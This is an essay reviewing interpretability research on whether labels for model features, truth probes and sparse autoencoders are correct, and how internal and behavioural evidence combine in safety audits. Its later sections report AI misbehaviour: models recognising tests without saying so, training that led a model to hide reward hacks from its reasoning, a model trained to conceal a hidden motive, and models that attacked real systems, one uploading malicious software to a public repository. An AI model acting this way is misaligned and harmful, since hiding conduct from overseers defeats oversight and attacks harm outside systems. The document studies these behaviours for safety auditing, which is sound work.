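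The study also cannot separate possible causes. The concentration of a feature's activity in one part of the picture predicted the scores better than agreement with people did (0.91), and Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the two properties may be correlated. The two models trained on category labels had also learned people's categories directly, which could explain both their agreement with people and the ease of locating their features. For now, the study gives the shared-similarities view modest support, and the same test is worth running on many more models.

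### Whose concepts are the standard?

Each of these studies compares models with "people", but people differ. The 4.7 million human judgements on THINGS came from right-handed, mostly American online workers with an average age of about 37, and these workers often disagreed with each other. A model that always predicted the most popular choice would match an individual's choice only about 67% of the time. CLIP's score of 50.7% is therefore about halfway between guessing and the best score any model could get.

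*Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) reviews decades of research in which people agreed surprisingly little about what falls under a concept, what defines it and which examples are typical. Experts disagreed as well. People tend to assume that others mean the same thing by a word as they do.

A 2023 study, which *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024) uses as its human baseline, measured how much people disagree about concepts. Participants judged which of two animals was more similar to a third, and did the same with American politicians. Researchers estimated from the answers that the probability of people having more than one concept for the same word was 0.43 for common animals and 0.69 for politicians. On average, two people picked at random were as likely to disagree about a concept as to agree.

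This seems to conflict with Suresh and colleagues, who found that people's concepts hardly changed between languages and tasks. But they compared group averages. Individual differences cancel out in an average, so two groups can look nearly identical even if any two of their members differ. The average is a sensible standard for a label that many people will read, but it may not match how any one of them uses the word.

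Disagreement about similarity also doesn't always mean disagreement about which things a word applies to. Two people may differ over whether a whale is more like a shark or a cow and still agree about which animals are whales. The two kinds of disagreement are harder to separate for politicians. Someone who thinks of a senator mainly as a moderate and someone who thinks of her mainly as a Republican will also differ over whether words like "extremist" apply to her.

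The fairest test of a model is therefore to compare it with a person as one would compare two people, as Xu and colleagues did. GPT-4 did well on this test for non-sensory qualities. But the test is easier to pass where people disagree. It can show that a model differs from people no more than they differ from each other, but not that readers of a label will understand it in the same way. *Too Categorical to be Human* found that language models can agree with one another about emotions more than people do. If one model labels another's features, the two may agree on a sharp boundary that human readers don't draw.

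### Which presuppositions hold

Models group known examples of broad everyday kinds, such as animals, food and vehicles, largely as people do, so the first thing a label presupposes mostly holds for these kinds. It holds less well for groups based on colour, texture or how people handle things, and for small subdivisions of a larger kind. Emotion words fall in between, because models get the broad layout right but make the boundaries too sharp.

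The evidence that models sort new cases as people would is weaker. Language models have read about nearly all of the 1,854 objects in THINGS, so success with those objects is little evidence of how they would sort unfamiliar ones. A label such as "dog" should hold for another ordinary photograph of a dog, but adversarial images show that it may not hold for pictures designed to mislead the network, which a safety monitor has to expect.

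Models differ from people most clearly in what they treat as relevant. They may sort by type where people sort by association, or respond to pixels that people can't see. Often the word still applies to the same things, so these differences are weaker evidence against the label "dog" than against the claim that the model has our concept of a dog.

People agree more about animals than about politicians, and none of these studies measured agreement about "deception" or "power-seeking". Those words are more like the political examples, because applying them means judging someone's intentions and conduct. Before comparing a model with people on such a label, a researcher could have several people sort the same difficult cases, since no feature can match everyone's sorting if people disagree.

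## Does the evidence pick out one concept, or would others fit as well?

Even if a feature sorts every tested case as people do, more than one concept may fit the result. A hiker's altimeter shows two ways this can happen. First, its dial can show metres or feet, and no reading favours one scale over the other. This choice is harmless because both descriptions are correct. Second, the altimeter responds to air pressure, which falls with height, so "height" and "low air pressure" fit its readings equally well until the weather changes. The reading can then rise by fifty metres overnight, although the altimeter hasn't moved. This choice matters because the wrong concept leads to mistakes in new conditions.

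Examples such as "grue" and "quus" show that someone can always invent a rival label for a feature. Experiments can show whether any rival is worth worrying about, and whether choosing the wrong label would mislead anyone.

### What a truth probe detects

A model sometimes writes things that it apparently represents as false, so researchers want to tell from its activations whether it represents a statement as true. Early probes for truth did well on statements like those in their training data, but Levinstein and Herrmann found in 2023 that one of these probes failed on statements containing the word "not".

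Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, investigated such failures in Meta's Llama 2 models. They used templates to write simple, uncontroversial statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and their negations. In some layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, one direction separated true from false statements about cities, and a second direction, roughly perpendicular to the first, separated true from false negated statements.

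Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model represents both truth and something like "close association", in the sense that Paris and France go together. A small example shows how this could mislead a probe. Write each activation as (truth, association), and suppose that association has twice as much effect as truth. "Paris is in France" is then (1, 2) and "Paris is in Japan" is (−1, −2), so a probe trained on such sentences may learn the direction (1, 2). "Paris is not in Japan" is true but names a city and country that don't go together, so its activation is (1, −2). The probe's reading is

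1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3

and the probe classifies a true sentence as false. If the training data also include negated sentences, the average true statement is (1, 0) and the average false one is (−1, 0). Association cancels out, and the direction from one average to the other is truth alone.

Adding negated statements about cities to the training data improved the probes, mainly on other negated statements. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers could classify statements about the English meanings of Spanish words as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. This is good evidence that the probes detect something more general than facts about cities or numbers.

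In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler described a similar pattern as a two-dimensional subspace. One direction separates true sentences from false ones, whether or not they are negated. The other points towards truth for affirmative sentences and away from it for negated ones. For sentences about cities, two labels fit this second direction, "the city and country go together" and "the sentence would be true without the word 'not'". The labels agree on every sentence of this form, so such data gives no reason to prefer either.

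### Sentences that separate the rivals

A language model is trained to predict likely text, so a direction that seems to track truth might instead track plausibility. In the largest Llama 2 model, the truth of affirmative statements correlated with their log probability at 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for statements about Spanish translations. For the negated versions, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still gives France the highest probability of any country.

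Researchers can therefore use negation to separate the two labels. The same method works for other rival labels, as in the invented examples below. The last two rows assume that most people believe the myth about the Great Wall.

| Sentence | True | Words that go together | Widely believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan. | No | No | No |
| Paris is not in France. | No | Yes | No |
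| Paris is not in Japan. | Yes | No | Yes |
| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. | No | Yes | Yes |
| The Great Wall of China is not visible from the Moon. | Yes | Yes | No |

A probe trained on the first two rows could have learned any of the three properties. The next two rows separate truth from word association, and the last two separate truth from common belief.

To test "plausible" as a label, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text that made no factual claims and ended with either the most likely word or the hundredth most likely. These probes did well on Spanish translations but worse than chance on some data where truth and probability diverged. "Plausible" is therefore the wrong label for the probes that also succeed on negated sentences. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that "widely believed" and "easy to verify" remain possible, because their statements were all uncontroversial.

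Sentences about popular myths would help, but only if the model has learned that the myths are false. If a probe gives a high reading on the Great Wall sentence, either the probe tracks common belief or the model has learned the myth as fact. Researchers would first have to rule out the second possibility, for instance by asking the model about the myth in several ways. They also can't write sentences to exclude a rival concept until they have thought of it.

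Marks and Tegmark tested steering by asking models to judge translations such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" while shifting their activations towards truth. A score of 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones, and 0 means that the shift had no effect. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction between the average activations for true and false statements about cities, including negated statements, scored 0.85. A direction computed the same way from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70. Truth and probability nearly coincide on these translations, which may explain why both directions worked. Successful steering therefore provides little support for "true" over "plausible" unless it also works on statements where the two differ.

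The method used to find the direction also mattered. A probe trained with logistic regression, a standard method, on the same statements about cities classified the translations about as accurately as the difference between averages, but steering with its direction scored only 0.33. Either direction can be used to tell whether a simple statement is true, but calling both "the truth direction" wrongly implies that changing the model's activations along them has the same effect.

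### Do the same features come back?

Researchers choose the concept a probe looks for, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces its own list of features. If those features were the model's real units, a second SAE trained on the same model should learn the same ones. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point. The SAEs shared about 30% of their features.

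Two dictionaries can rebuild the same activations equally well from different directions, so a mismatch between their feature lists doesn't show that either list is wrong. It does undermine the claim that a dictionary lists *the* features of a model. It also means that failing to find a "deception" feature in one dictionary is weak evidence that the model has no such concept.

The size of the dictionary matters too. As it grows, a broad feature may be replaced by several narrower ones, called splitting, or it may remain but stop firing on cases that a narrower feature now covers, called absorption. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, measured this for features that detect text beginning with the letter *a*. They studied Google's Gemini Embedding 2, a model that turns each text into a single list of numbers. The table shows how often the best "begins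 with *a*" feature fired on texts with each opening, for three dictionary sizes.

| Features in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of those cases instead. The label "begins with *a*" is wrong here, because it would pass a test on "ah" but fail on most texts beginning with "ab".

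The pressure to use few directions, which can lead an SAE to learn "purple" instead of "red" and "blue", also causes absorption. Suppose a model represents "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. If the SAE has room for only two features, the best choice is "pet dog" and "pet cat", which leaves no feature that fires on pets in general. Similarly, a broad "deception" feature could fail to fire on invoice fraud if the SAE also had a feature for that kind of fraud, and a monitor that watched only the broad feature would miss it.

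### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues think that there is a stable set of features behind these changes. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list:

activation = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₃a₃ + …

Each *a* is a direction, called an atom, and each *z* gives the strength of that atom in the input. At most K atoms are present at once. Peng and colleagues prove that if the inputs combine the atoms in enough ways, the list is unique in the sense that any shorter list that still rebuilds every activation exactly must use at least 2K directions for some inputs.

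They illustrate the pressure towards shared units with the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree in a field, which takes a second word meaning "without the sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would have been more efficient.

A second theorem concerns dictionaries too small to hold all the atoms. If a dictionary has m features, it recovers any atom that meets this condition:

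frequency of the atom ≥ C × combined frequency of all atoms outside the m most common

where C is a constant. Small dictionaries should therefore find the commonest atoms, and larger ones should keep these and add rarer ones.

Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger dictionary. Pairs of dictionaries trained on different texts shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, compared with a median of 1% for principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions. As the table shows, the "begins with *a*" feature returned in the largest dictionary. It never disappeared when the team let the smaller dictionaries use more directions at once, so the limit on active directions may cause more of the splitting than dictionary size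 does.

The 70% figure is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's 30%, because their dictionaries were much larger. Large dictionaries contain many rare features, and Peng and colleagues found that common features were the most likely to persist. If the theory is right, labels for everyday topics rest on fairly stable features, while labels for topics that are rare in the SAE's training text, which may include some kinds of deception, rest on less stable ones.

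The theorems assume that atoms exist, so they can't prove it. The tests also used embedding models, and Peng and colleagues name the internal activations of other language models as a natural next step. Even full confirmation would establish only that the atoms are unique. A researcher who had found the right atom could still wonder whether it represents what is true or what people believe.

### When a concept is a curve

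Some concepts don't seem to fit on a single direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, plotted Llama 3.1 8B's activations for days of the week, temperatures, ages and colours. The days lie in order around a circle, an example of the smooth, curved arrangements called manifolds. When the team moved the model's activations from the centre of "Wednesday" to the centre of "Thursday", its next-word probabilities changed smoothly.

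An SAE can represent the circle with a small group of features that together span its plane, or with local features, one for Wednesday, another for Thursday and so on. The team trained five kinds of SAE and found a mixture of the two, in which many partly redundant features jointly represent each curve. Most SAEs represented years with some features that fired on a particular last digit and others that carried information about the decade.

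Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains why SAEs disagree. One SAE might divide the temperature scale at 10 and 20 degrees, and another at 15 and 25. Both divisions are correct, so the difference is as harmless as the one between metres and feet. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't show how much of the disagreement comes from curved concepts. The labels can still mislead someone who uses them for steering, because strengthening one local feature may push the activation off the curve instead of along it.

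Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, prove a related limit for standard SAEs. A single feature can separate a concept from everything else only if a flat boundary can put all of the concept's cases on one side and everything else on the other. If activations for "cold", "lukewarm" and "hot" lie in that order along a line, no single boundary isolates "lukewarm". But one feature may fire on anything warmer than cold and another on anything cooler than hot, so that only lukewarm things activate both. "Lukewarm" would then be a correct label for the pair, but not for either feature alone.

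Peng and colleagues reply that curves are compatible with atoms. If features tend to activate together in certain patterns, their combinations can trace a curve even when their directions are unrelated. Small sets of SAE features did reproduce the curves for dates and colours. The same activations therefore fit both an account in which the curve is the real unit and one in which it is a by-product of many small units. The choice between these accounts may not matter to a researcher who only wants to read the day of the week from the activations, but it does matter for deciding what to steer.

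### Labels that fit without showing what the model learned

If a method produces sensible labels even for a network that has learned nothing, its labels can't be evidence of learning. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on language models with random weights. Automatic labels for the resulting features scored about as well as labels for features from trained models.

This probably happens because even a random network turns the word "dog" into similar numbers each time it occurs, so an SAE can find a direction that fires on it. The label "the word 'dog'" is then accurate and will hold on new text, but it doesn't show that the network has learned about dogs. A comparison with random weights shows how much of a label's score comes from the input text, which matters most for labels meant to describe more than particular words.

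Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, ran a different control, in which the vision model was trained but the SAE was not. They began with photographs of birds for which people had recorded attributes such as the pattern on the belly. For each attribute, they found the features whose firing best matched those records. Then they used an image editor to change one attribute and leave the rest of the picture alone, for example by giving a plain belly stripes. The score for these edits was

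score = change in firing for the added attribute − change in firing for the removed one

If the features matched to "striped" fired on 50% more of the pictures after the edits, and those matched to "plain" fired on 30% fewer, the score would be 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8.

The score fell to nearly zero when the team replaced trained SAEs with untrained ones. Some existing measures did much worse on this test. One measure of whether each feature responds to similar pictures hardly changed, and another gave the untrained SAE a higher score than the trained one.

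On the bird photographs, as the dictionary of one common type of SAE grew to 2,048 features, the match with people's records improved, but the score on edited pictures peaked early and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary offers more candidates, so it is easier to find a feature that happens to coincide with striped bellies, perhaps because it responds to something else about the same birds. The label for such a feature fits the original photographs but fails when only the belly changes. The problem was milder in other types of SAE, and Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

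Relations between features can mislead in the same way. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs in which a broad feature is usually active whenever a narrow one is, as "tennis" should be when "tennis racket" is. Six types of SAE for image models produced mostly shallow hierarchies, and only one regularly went beyond two levels. Many of the groupings made sense, such as roosters, hens and eggs under chickens.

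In one hierarchy of features, angels came under birds, probably because of their wings and feathers, so the label "bird" would have fitted most of the examples and still been wrong. In another, swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables shared a broad feature. Labelling it "body of water" would have been a similar mistake, because the image model had learned from captions as well as pictures, and all of these can go with the word "pool" in captions.

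Grandien and colleagues also found a milder form of absorption. The broad feature often stayed active, but its activation didn't rise with the narrow feature's, and in some cases it was weaker when the narrow feature was stronger. An alarm set to sound when the "weapon" feature reaches a certain level might therefore fail to sound for the clearest picture of a rifle. It would be safe to treat activation of the "weapon" feature as some sign of a weapon, but not to treat its strength as the amount of evidence for one.

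### When the map can match anything

The tests so far mostly concern single features and small groups. Causal abstraction tests a more detailed claim, that a network carries out a proposed algorithm, by exchanging internal states. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without further restrictions this method rules out almost no algorithms, even though such a detailed claim seems harder to satisfy by accident.

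To make an exchange, researchers first need a map from the network's activations to the variables of the algorithm. Usually this map is linear, which amounts to choosing directions. But the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map, however complicated. Sutter and colleagues show that, with this freedom, some map matches any network to any algorithm for the same task. The proof makes five assumptions:

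1. The possible inputs can be counted, as finite strings of text can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
3. From every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
5. The network gives the right answers.

The map itself can supply the computation attributed to the network. The earlier example was the claim that a network adds *a*, *b* and *c* by first computing *a* + *b*. Because every input has its own activation, a map can identify the input from the activation and assign it the right value of *a* + *b*, even if the network never computes that sum. Suppose researchers run the network on 1, 2 and 3 but replace the supposed value of *a* + *b* with 10, so that the algorithm gives 13. Some activation makes the network's later layers output 13, and the map can match the altered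 values to that activation, so the network passes the test because the answer was already built into the map.

Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps of this kind on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences like the one about Mary and Tom in the shop, and the proposed algorithm had a variable for the order of the names. Models with random weights couldn't do the task, yet the flexible maps matched them to the algorithm almost perfectly. Linear maps did well only once the largest model had learned the task.

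The philosopher Hilary Putnam similarly argued in 1988 that any ordinary physical object, even a rock, carries out every simple program. The rock is never in the same state twice, so one can list its states from moment to moment and pair each with a step of the program. Critics, including Chalmers, replied that a system carries out a program only if it would also have responded correctly to inputs it never received. That reply works less well against Sutter and colleagues, because their maps pass tests in which researchers change the model's internal states. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses their result as a return of the older triviality problem. On its account, the answer to that problem depends on which operations on a system may count as evidence that it carries out a computation.

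The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps. This blocks the proof, but researchers need a reason to think that the network stores information linearly. If they adopt linear maps for convenience, they may miss a variable that the network uses, as they did at first with the Othello board. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports that in 2025 no large language model was yet known to store such a variable non-linearly, though some features need more than one dimension. Neuroscientists also rely on linear maps, and they disagree about whether such maps permit too much or too little.

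Other proposals tighten the rules further. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that can't magnify activations. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends giving each variable its own part of the network, penalising maps that ignore real causal influences, and changing several variables at once. It acknowledges that contrived maps can still pass. Assigning each variable to a part also specifies where the network represents it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm doesn't show this, even if they agree under every intervention.

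Another reply is to test the map on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained maps on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with another, the maps failed. Requiring a map to generalise is easier to justify than requiring it to be simple, because anyone who uses a label expects it to hold beyond the examples that produced it. But the same maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, including in models with random weights, so the test cases have to differ from the training data in the right way.

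Even when a simple map holds on new cases, several descriptions may fit it. If a network stores *a* + *b* while adding three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, one researcher may label the stored value "*a* + *b*" and another "the answer minus *c*". Both labels will be correct for every input, so testing more inputs can't decide between them. The labels "*a* + *b*" and "twice *a*", however, agree only when *a* and *b* are equal. Researchers who had tested only such inputs could decide between these labels by testing one input where *a* and *b* differ.

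## What to conclude when internal and behavioural evidence differ

A label can fit an internal state in every test researchers run, even when the model's behaviour shows no sign of that state. Anthropic faced this conflict in 2026 when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Some of the model's activations suggested that it suspected it was being tested, but its written reasoning usually did not mention this.

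### Suspicions the model doesn't mention

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in ordinary use, so testers want to know when a model has recognised a test. Sometimes the model writes this in its reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for cases where a model recognises a test without writing so, using natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which translate activations into English. In one run of a blackmail scenario similar to the one in the emotion study, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail anyone or mention a test, but an NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

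To measure how common this is, the team picked 50 tokens at random from the model's responses in each conversation and used an NLA to describe the activation at each one. It used a language model to classify whether each description referred to a test. It counted a conversation as "aware" if any of the 50 descriptions did. Two of the researchers labelled 186 descriptions by hand, and their labels matched the language model's on 97% of them.

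Anthropic applied this measure to 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of ability. On ten of them, the model counted as aware of being tested in more than 5% of conversations, and on seven of those ten it never wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic reports a rate of 16% for a test of whether the model destroys files while programming and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. In real use, the rate was under 1% for claude.ai conversations that users had agreed to share for training and 4% (2 of 50) for Anthropic's internal sessions with its programming tool, Claude Code.

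Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat 4% as the approximate rate of false alarms. But 2 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a result just above 5% means little, while 26% is harder to dismiss. The results also depend on the number of descriptions. If each one had a 0.08% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in a conversation would be

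1 − 0.9992⁵⁰ ≈ 4%

With 200 descriptions, it would be about 15%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their rule arbitrary and recommend the measure only for comparisons. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time.

### Support without direct confirmation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the model's actual belief is unobservable, so nobody can check these results against it. Instead, they varied factors that should make the model more or less suspicious and checked whether the measure changed as predicted.

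One such prediction was that tests and real use would differ, and another concerned steering. The team made a vector from the difference between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched prompt that didn't. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the vector raised the measure and subtracting the vector lowered it.

They also had Claude rewrite the user prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. The measure was lower or unchanged on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

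Doctors assess pain questionnaires in a similar way. They can't observe a patient's pain directly, but they have more reason to trust a questionnaire if its scores rise after surgery and fall after an anaesthetic. Each successful prediction counts against explanations that predict no change. For example, if mentions of tests appeared in the NLA's output at random, more realistic prompts wouldn't make them less frequent.

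A rival label, such as "recognises an exam format", is harder to exclude if it predicts the same changes. Some of the descriptions counted as showing awareness of a test mention a "GPQA-style question" or a "swebench task format", which refer to published benchmarks. A person can recognise an old exam question without thinking that someone is examining her now, and the model may likewise recognise only the format. Rewriting the chemistry question removed the exam format and also made a test seem less likely, so it doesn't separate the two labels. The blackmail scenario separates them better because it doesn't look like an exam.

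Steering does little to rule out this rival explanation. The vector adds the idea of testing to the model's activations, and an NLA should report that idea whether or not the model applies it to its own situation. Both of the Claude Code sessions that counted as aware were conversations about designing evaluations, so the idea was probably active because of the topic. Chalmers raised this problem with "kill" and "humans".

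Evidence about what an internal state does can help show whether a model suspects a test or merely recognises an exam format. When researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's misaligned behaviour increased. This result favours "suspects a test", at least for that model and vector, because merely recognising an exam format would give a model little reason to behave better.

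Researchers could also ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise against relying on its reply, because the model might work out the answer only when asked, by looking back over the whole conversation, and because a deceptive model might lie.

### Four combinations of evidence

The table shows what researchers can conclude when internal and behavioural signs of a state agree or differ.

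| Internal sign | Behavioural sign | What researchers can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | The label is well supported, if the two signs are independent |
| Present | Absent | The state may exist without showing, but it needs further tests |
| Absent | Present | The internal method may have missed the state, or the behaviour may have another cause |
| Absent | Absent | The state is less likely, but how much less depends on how often each method misses it |

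Internal and behavioural evidence aren't independent if one copies the other. An NLA applied to the activations at the words "this may be a test" will probably produce text that mentions a test, whether or not the model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked mainly at evaluations where the model wrote almost nothing about being tested.

An internal sign alone needs further tests, because taking it at face value can lead developers to try to fix the wrong problem. In one case, Opus 4.6 received an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and used a tool that researchers had set to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception, but only where the model wrote its answer, not before it, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive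 the user. They then traced which features had influenced the answer and found that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied more on its own result.

In the blackmail evaluation, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA measure indicated. This is partly because the measure sampled only 50 tokens from a response of several thousand, and the model may state its suspicion in only one place. But even the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to such statements didn't mention a test. The NLA can therefore miss a suspicion that the model states openly, so the absence of suspicion in its descriptions is weak evidence that a model suspects nothing.

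### Why a good detector can usually be wrong

Suppose a model suspects a test in 1% of real conversations, and a detector flags 80% of conversations in which the model suspects a test and 4% of those in which it doesn't. The 4% matches the rate for Claude Code, and the other numbers are invented.

Out of 10,000 conversations, the model suspects a test in 100, and the detector flags 80 of them. It also flags 4% of the other 9,900, which is 396. The chance that a flagged conversation involves real suspicion is

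80 ÷ (80 + 396) ≈ 17%

About five out of six flags are false alarms, because the model suspects a test in so few of the conversations. If it instead suspected a test in half of the 10,000 conversations, as it might on safety tests, the detector would raise 4,000 correct flags and 200 false ones, so 95% of its flags would be right. The detector is equally good in both cases, but the same reading can be convincing on a safety test and doubtful in ordinary use.

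Now suppose that researchers ask the model about each flagged conversation. It admits suspicion in 50% of the cases where it had any, and wrongly claims suspicion in 5% of the cases where it had none. This leaves 40 of the 80 correct flags and about 20 of the 396 false ones, so the chance of real suspicion rises to about 67%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Each sign multiplies the odds by its rate when the state is present divided by its rate when the state is absent:

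odds = (1 ÷ 99) × (80 ÷ 4) × (50 ÷ 5) ≈ 2 to 1

This calculation assumes that the two methods produce false alarms independently. If conversations about designing evaluations both set off the detector and lead the model to answer yes, the second method adds much less, because it repeats the first method's errors. If the model answered yes in half of the 396 false alarms, 198 of them would remain along with the 40 correct flags, and the chance that a flag was correct would be only 17%.

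What we can conclude from a negative result also depends on how common the state is. In ordinary use, there is only a 0.2% chance that the model suspects a test in a conversation the detector doesn't flag. If the model suspects a test in half of all conversations, that chance rises to about 17%.

### When training changes what a model writes

Training can change what a model writes about its actions without improving those actions. Trusting the model's behaviour, especially its written reasoning, may therefore not resolve a conflict between internal and behavioural evidence.

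One example is a small training run at Google that was not part of any production model. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words about hacking became 61% rarer. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

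If the number of hacks had also risen by 26%, from 100 to 126, the model would have mentioned 89 of them at the start and 80 at the end. Someone who counted only the hacks it mentioned would have reported that hacking fell by about 10%.

In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Two runs can't show how large the effect would be in other models, but its direction is what one would expect when training penalises a model for mentioning something. Dragan and Popa cite the result as a reason Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

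The same problem affects tests of internal methods. If researchers checked a perfect internal detector of shortcuts against the model's own admissions, the detector would seem to be wrong about 36.4% of the shortcuts by the end of the run, because the model had left them out of its reasoning. Researchers should instead check the detector against the solutions.

Written reasoning can mislead even without such a penalty. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) reports that models asked "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible-looking argument each time. A bias towards "yes" would explain both answers better than the arguments do. The models in that study are now old, so current ones may do this more or less often.

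### Using both kinds of evidence in audits

Auditors often use internal evidence to form a hypothesis and other evidence to test it. They did this when investigating why an early version of Opus 4.6 assumed that some users writing in English were Russian speakers. In one case, the model had replied to an English prompt in Russian.

The prompt's mention of vodka doesn't seem to explain this, because the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the NLA's descriptions mentioned the right language well before the switch and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

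Because the signs appeared before any plausible cue, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data, which led them to the prompts with untranslated answers. They needed the NLA only to decide where to look, and anyone with access to the training data could check the result without trusting the NLA.

Anthropic's audit of a Claude model with a hidden motive compared results with and without tools for examining the model's internals. Researchers had trained the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, on invented documents about a paper that listed 52 errors in the system that graded its answers. They then trained it to act on 47 of those errors and conceal why. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the model. In some versions of the test, it could also use an NLA or a sparse autoencoder, or search the training data.

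In a typical successful audit with an NLA, the agent first got the model to show one of its odd habits, such as adding chocolate to a recipe. It then ran the NLA on the response and found descriptions that connected the habit with known errors in the grading system. The NLA mainly helped the agent connect a habit with the motive behind it, which behaviour alone rarely revealed. It didn't significantly increase the number of habits the agent found.

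The NLA raised the success rate, but most attempts without the training data still failed. The choice of layer also mattered. The output of an NLA for a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned the grading system, while the output of one for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular habits. When agents could search the documents that had taught the model about the errors, they did well with search alone, and adding an NLA didn't help.

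### What Claude believed during real break-ins

Anthropic also had to weigh the two kinds of evidence after its models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reports that the models had been told they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to it. The models often wrote that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic initially concluded that this belief was why they had attacked real targets.

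In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment, which also covers a fourth incident. In it, the company regrets having made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The assessment uses four kinds of evidence: the models' written reasoning, their answers to follow-up questions, reruns from edited versions of the transcripts, and interpretability tools.

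In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public repository, and fifteen outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model clearly treated new evidence as a sign that it was on the real internet only three times, in about 1% of its actions. But when researchers showed the same evidence to separate copies of Mythos 5, one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but its situation biased its interpretation.

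The model's answers also varied for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Soon after it decided to upload the software, it acknowledged a possible effect on real systems in up to 88% of answers, but the rate was near zero by the time of the upload. It also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question included a promise that operators wouldn't read the answer (27%, compared with 13%).

In the reruns, researchers tested whether the model's stated belief affected what it did. They added clearer evidence that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. The model wrote that its target might be real in 88% of reruns with this evidence, compared with about 11% without it, but it went ahead in about 45% either way. It stopped trying to upload the software by its original route only when a message stated outright that it had reached a live computer on the public internet.

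The stated belief mattered much more in another incident, which involved an unreleased research model. The model stopped its attack in every rerun when researchers inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the internet was real, but never stopped when the inserted sentence said that the internet was simulated. So a written belief can predict one model's actions well and another's poorly, even when both write much the same thing.

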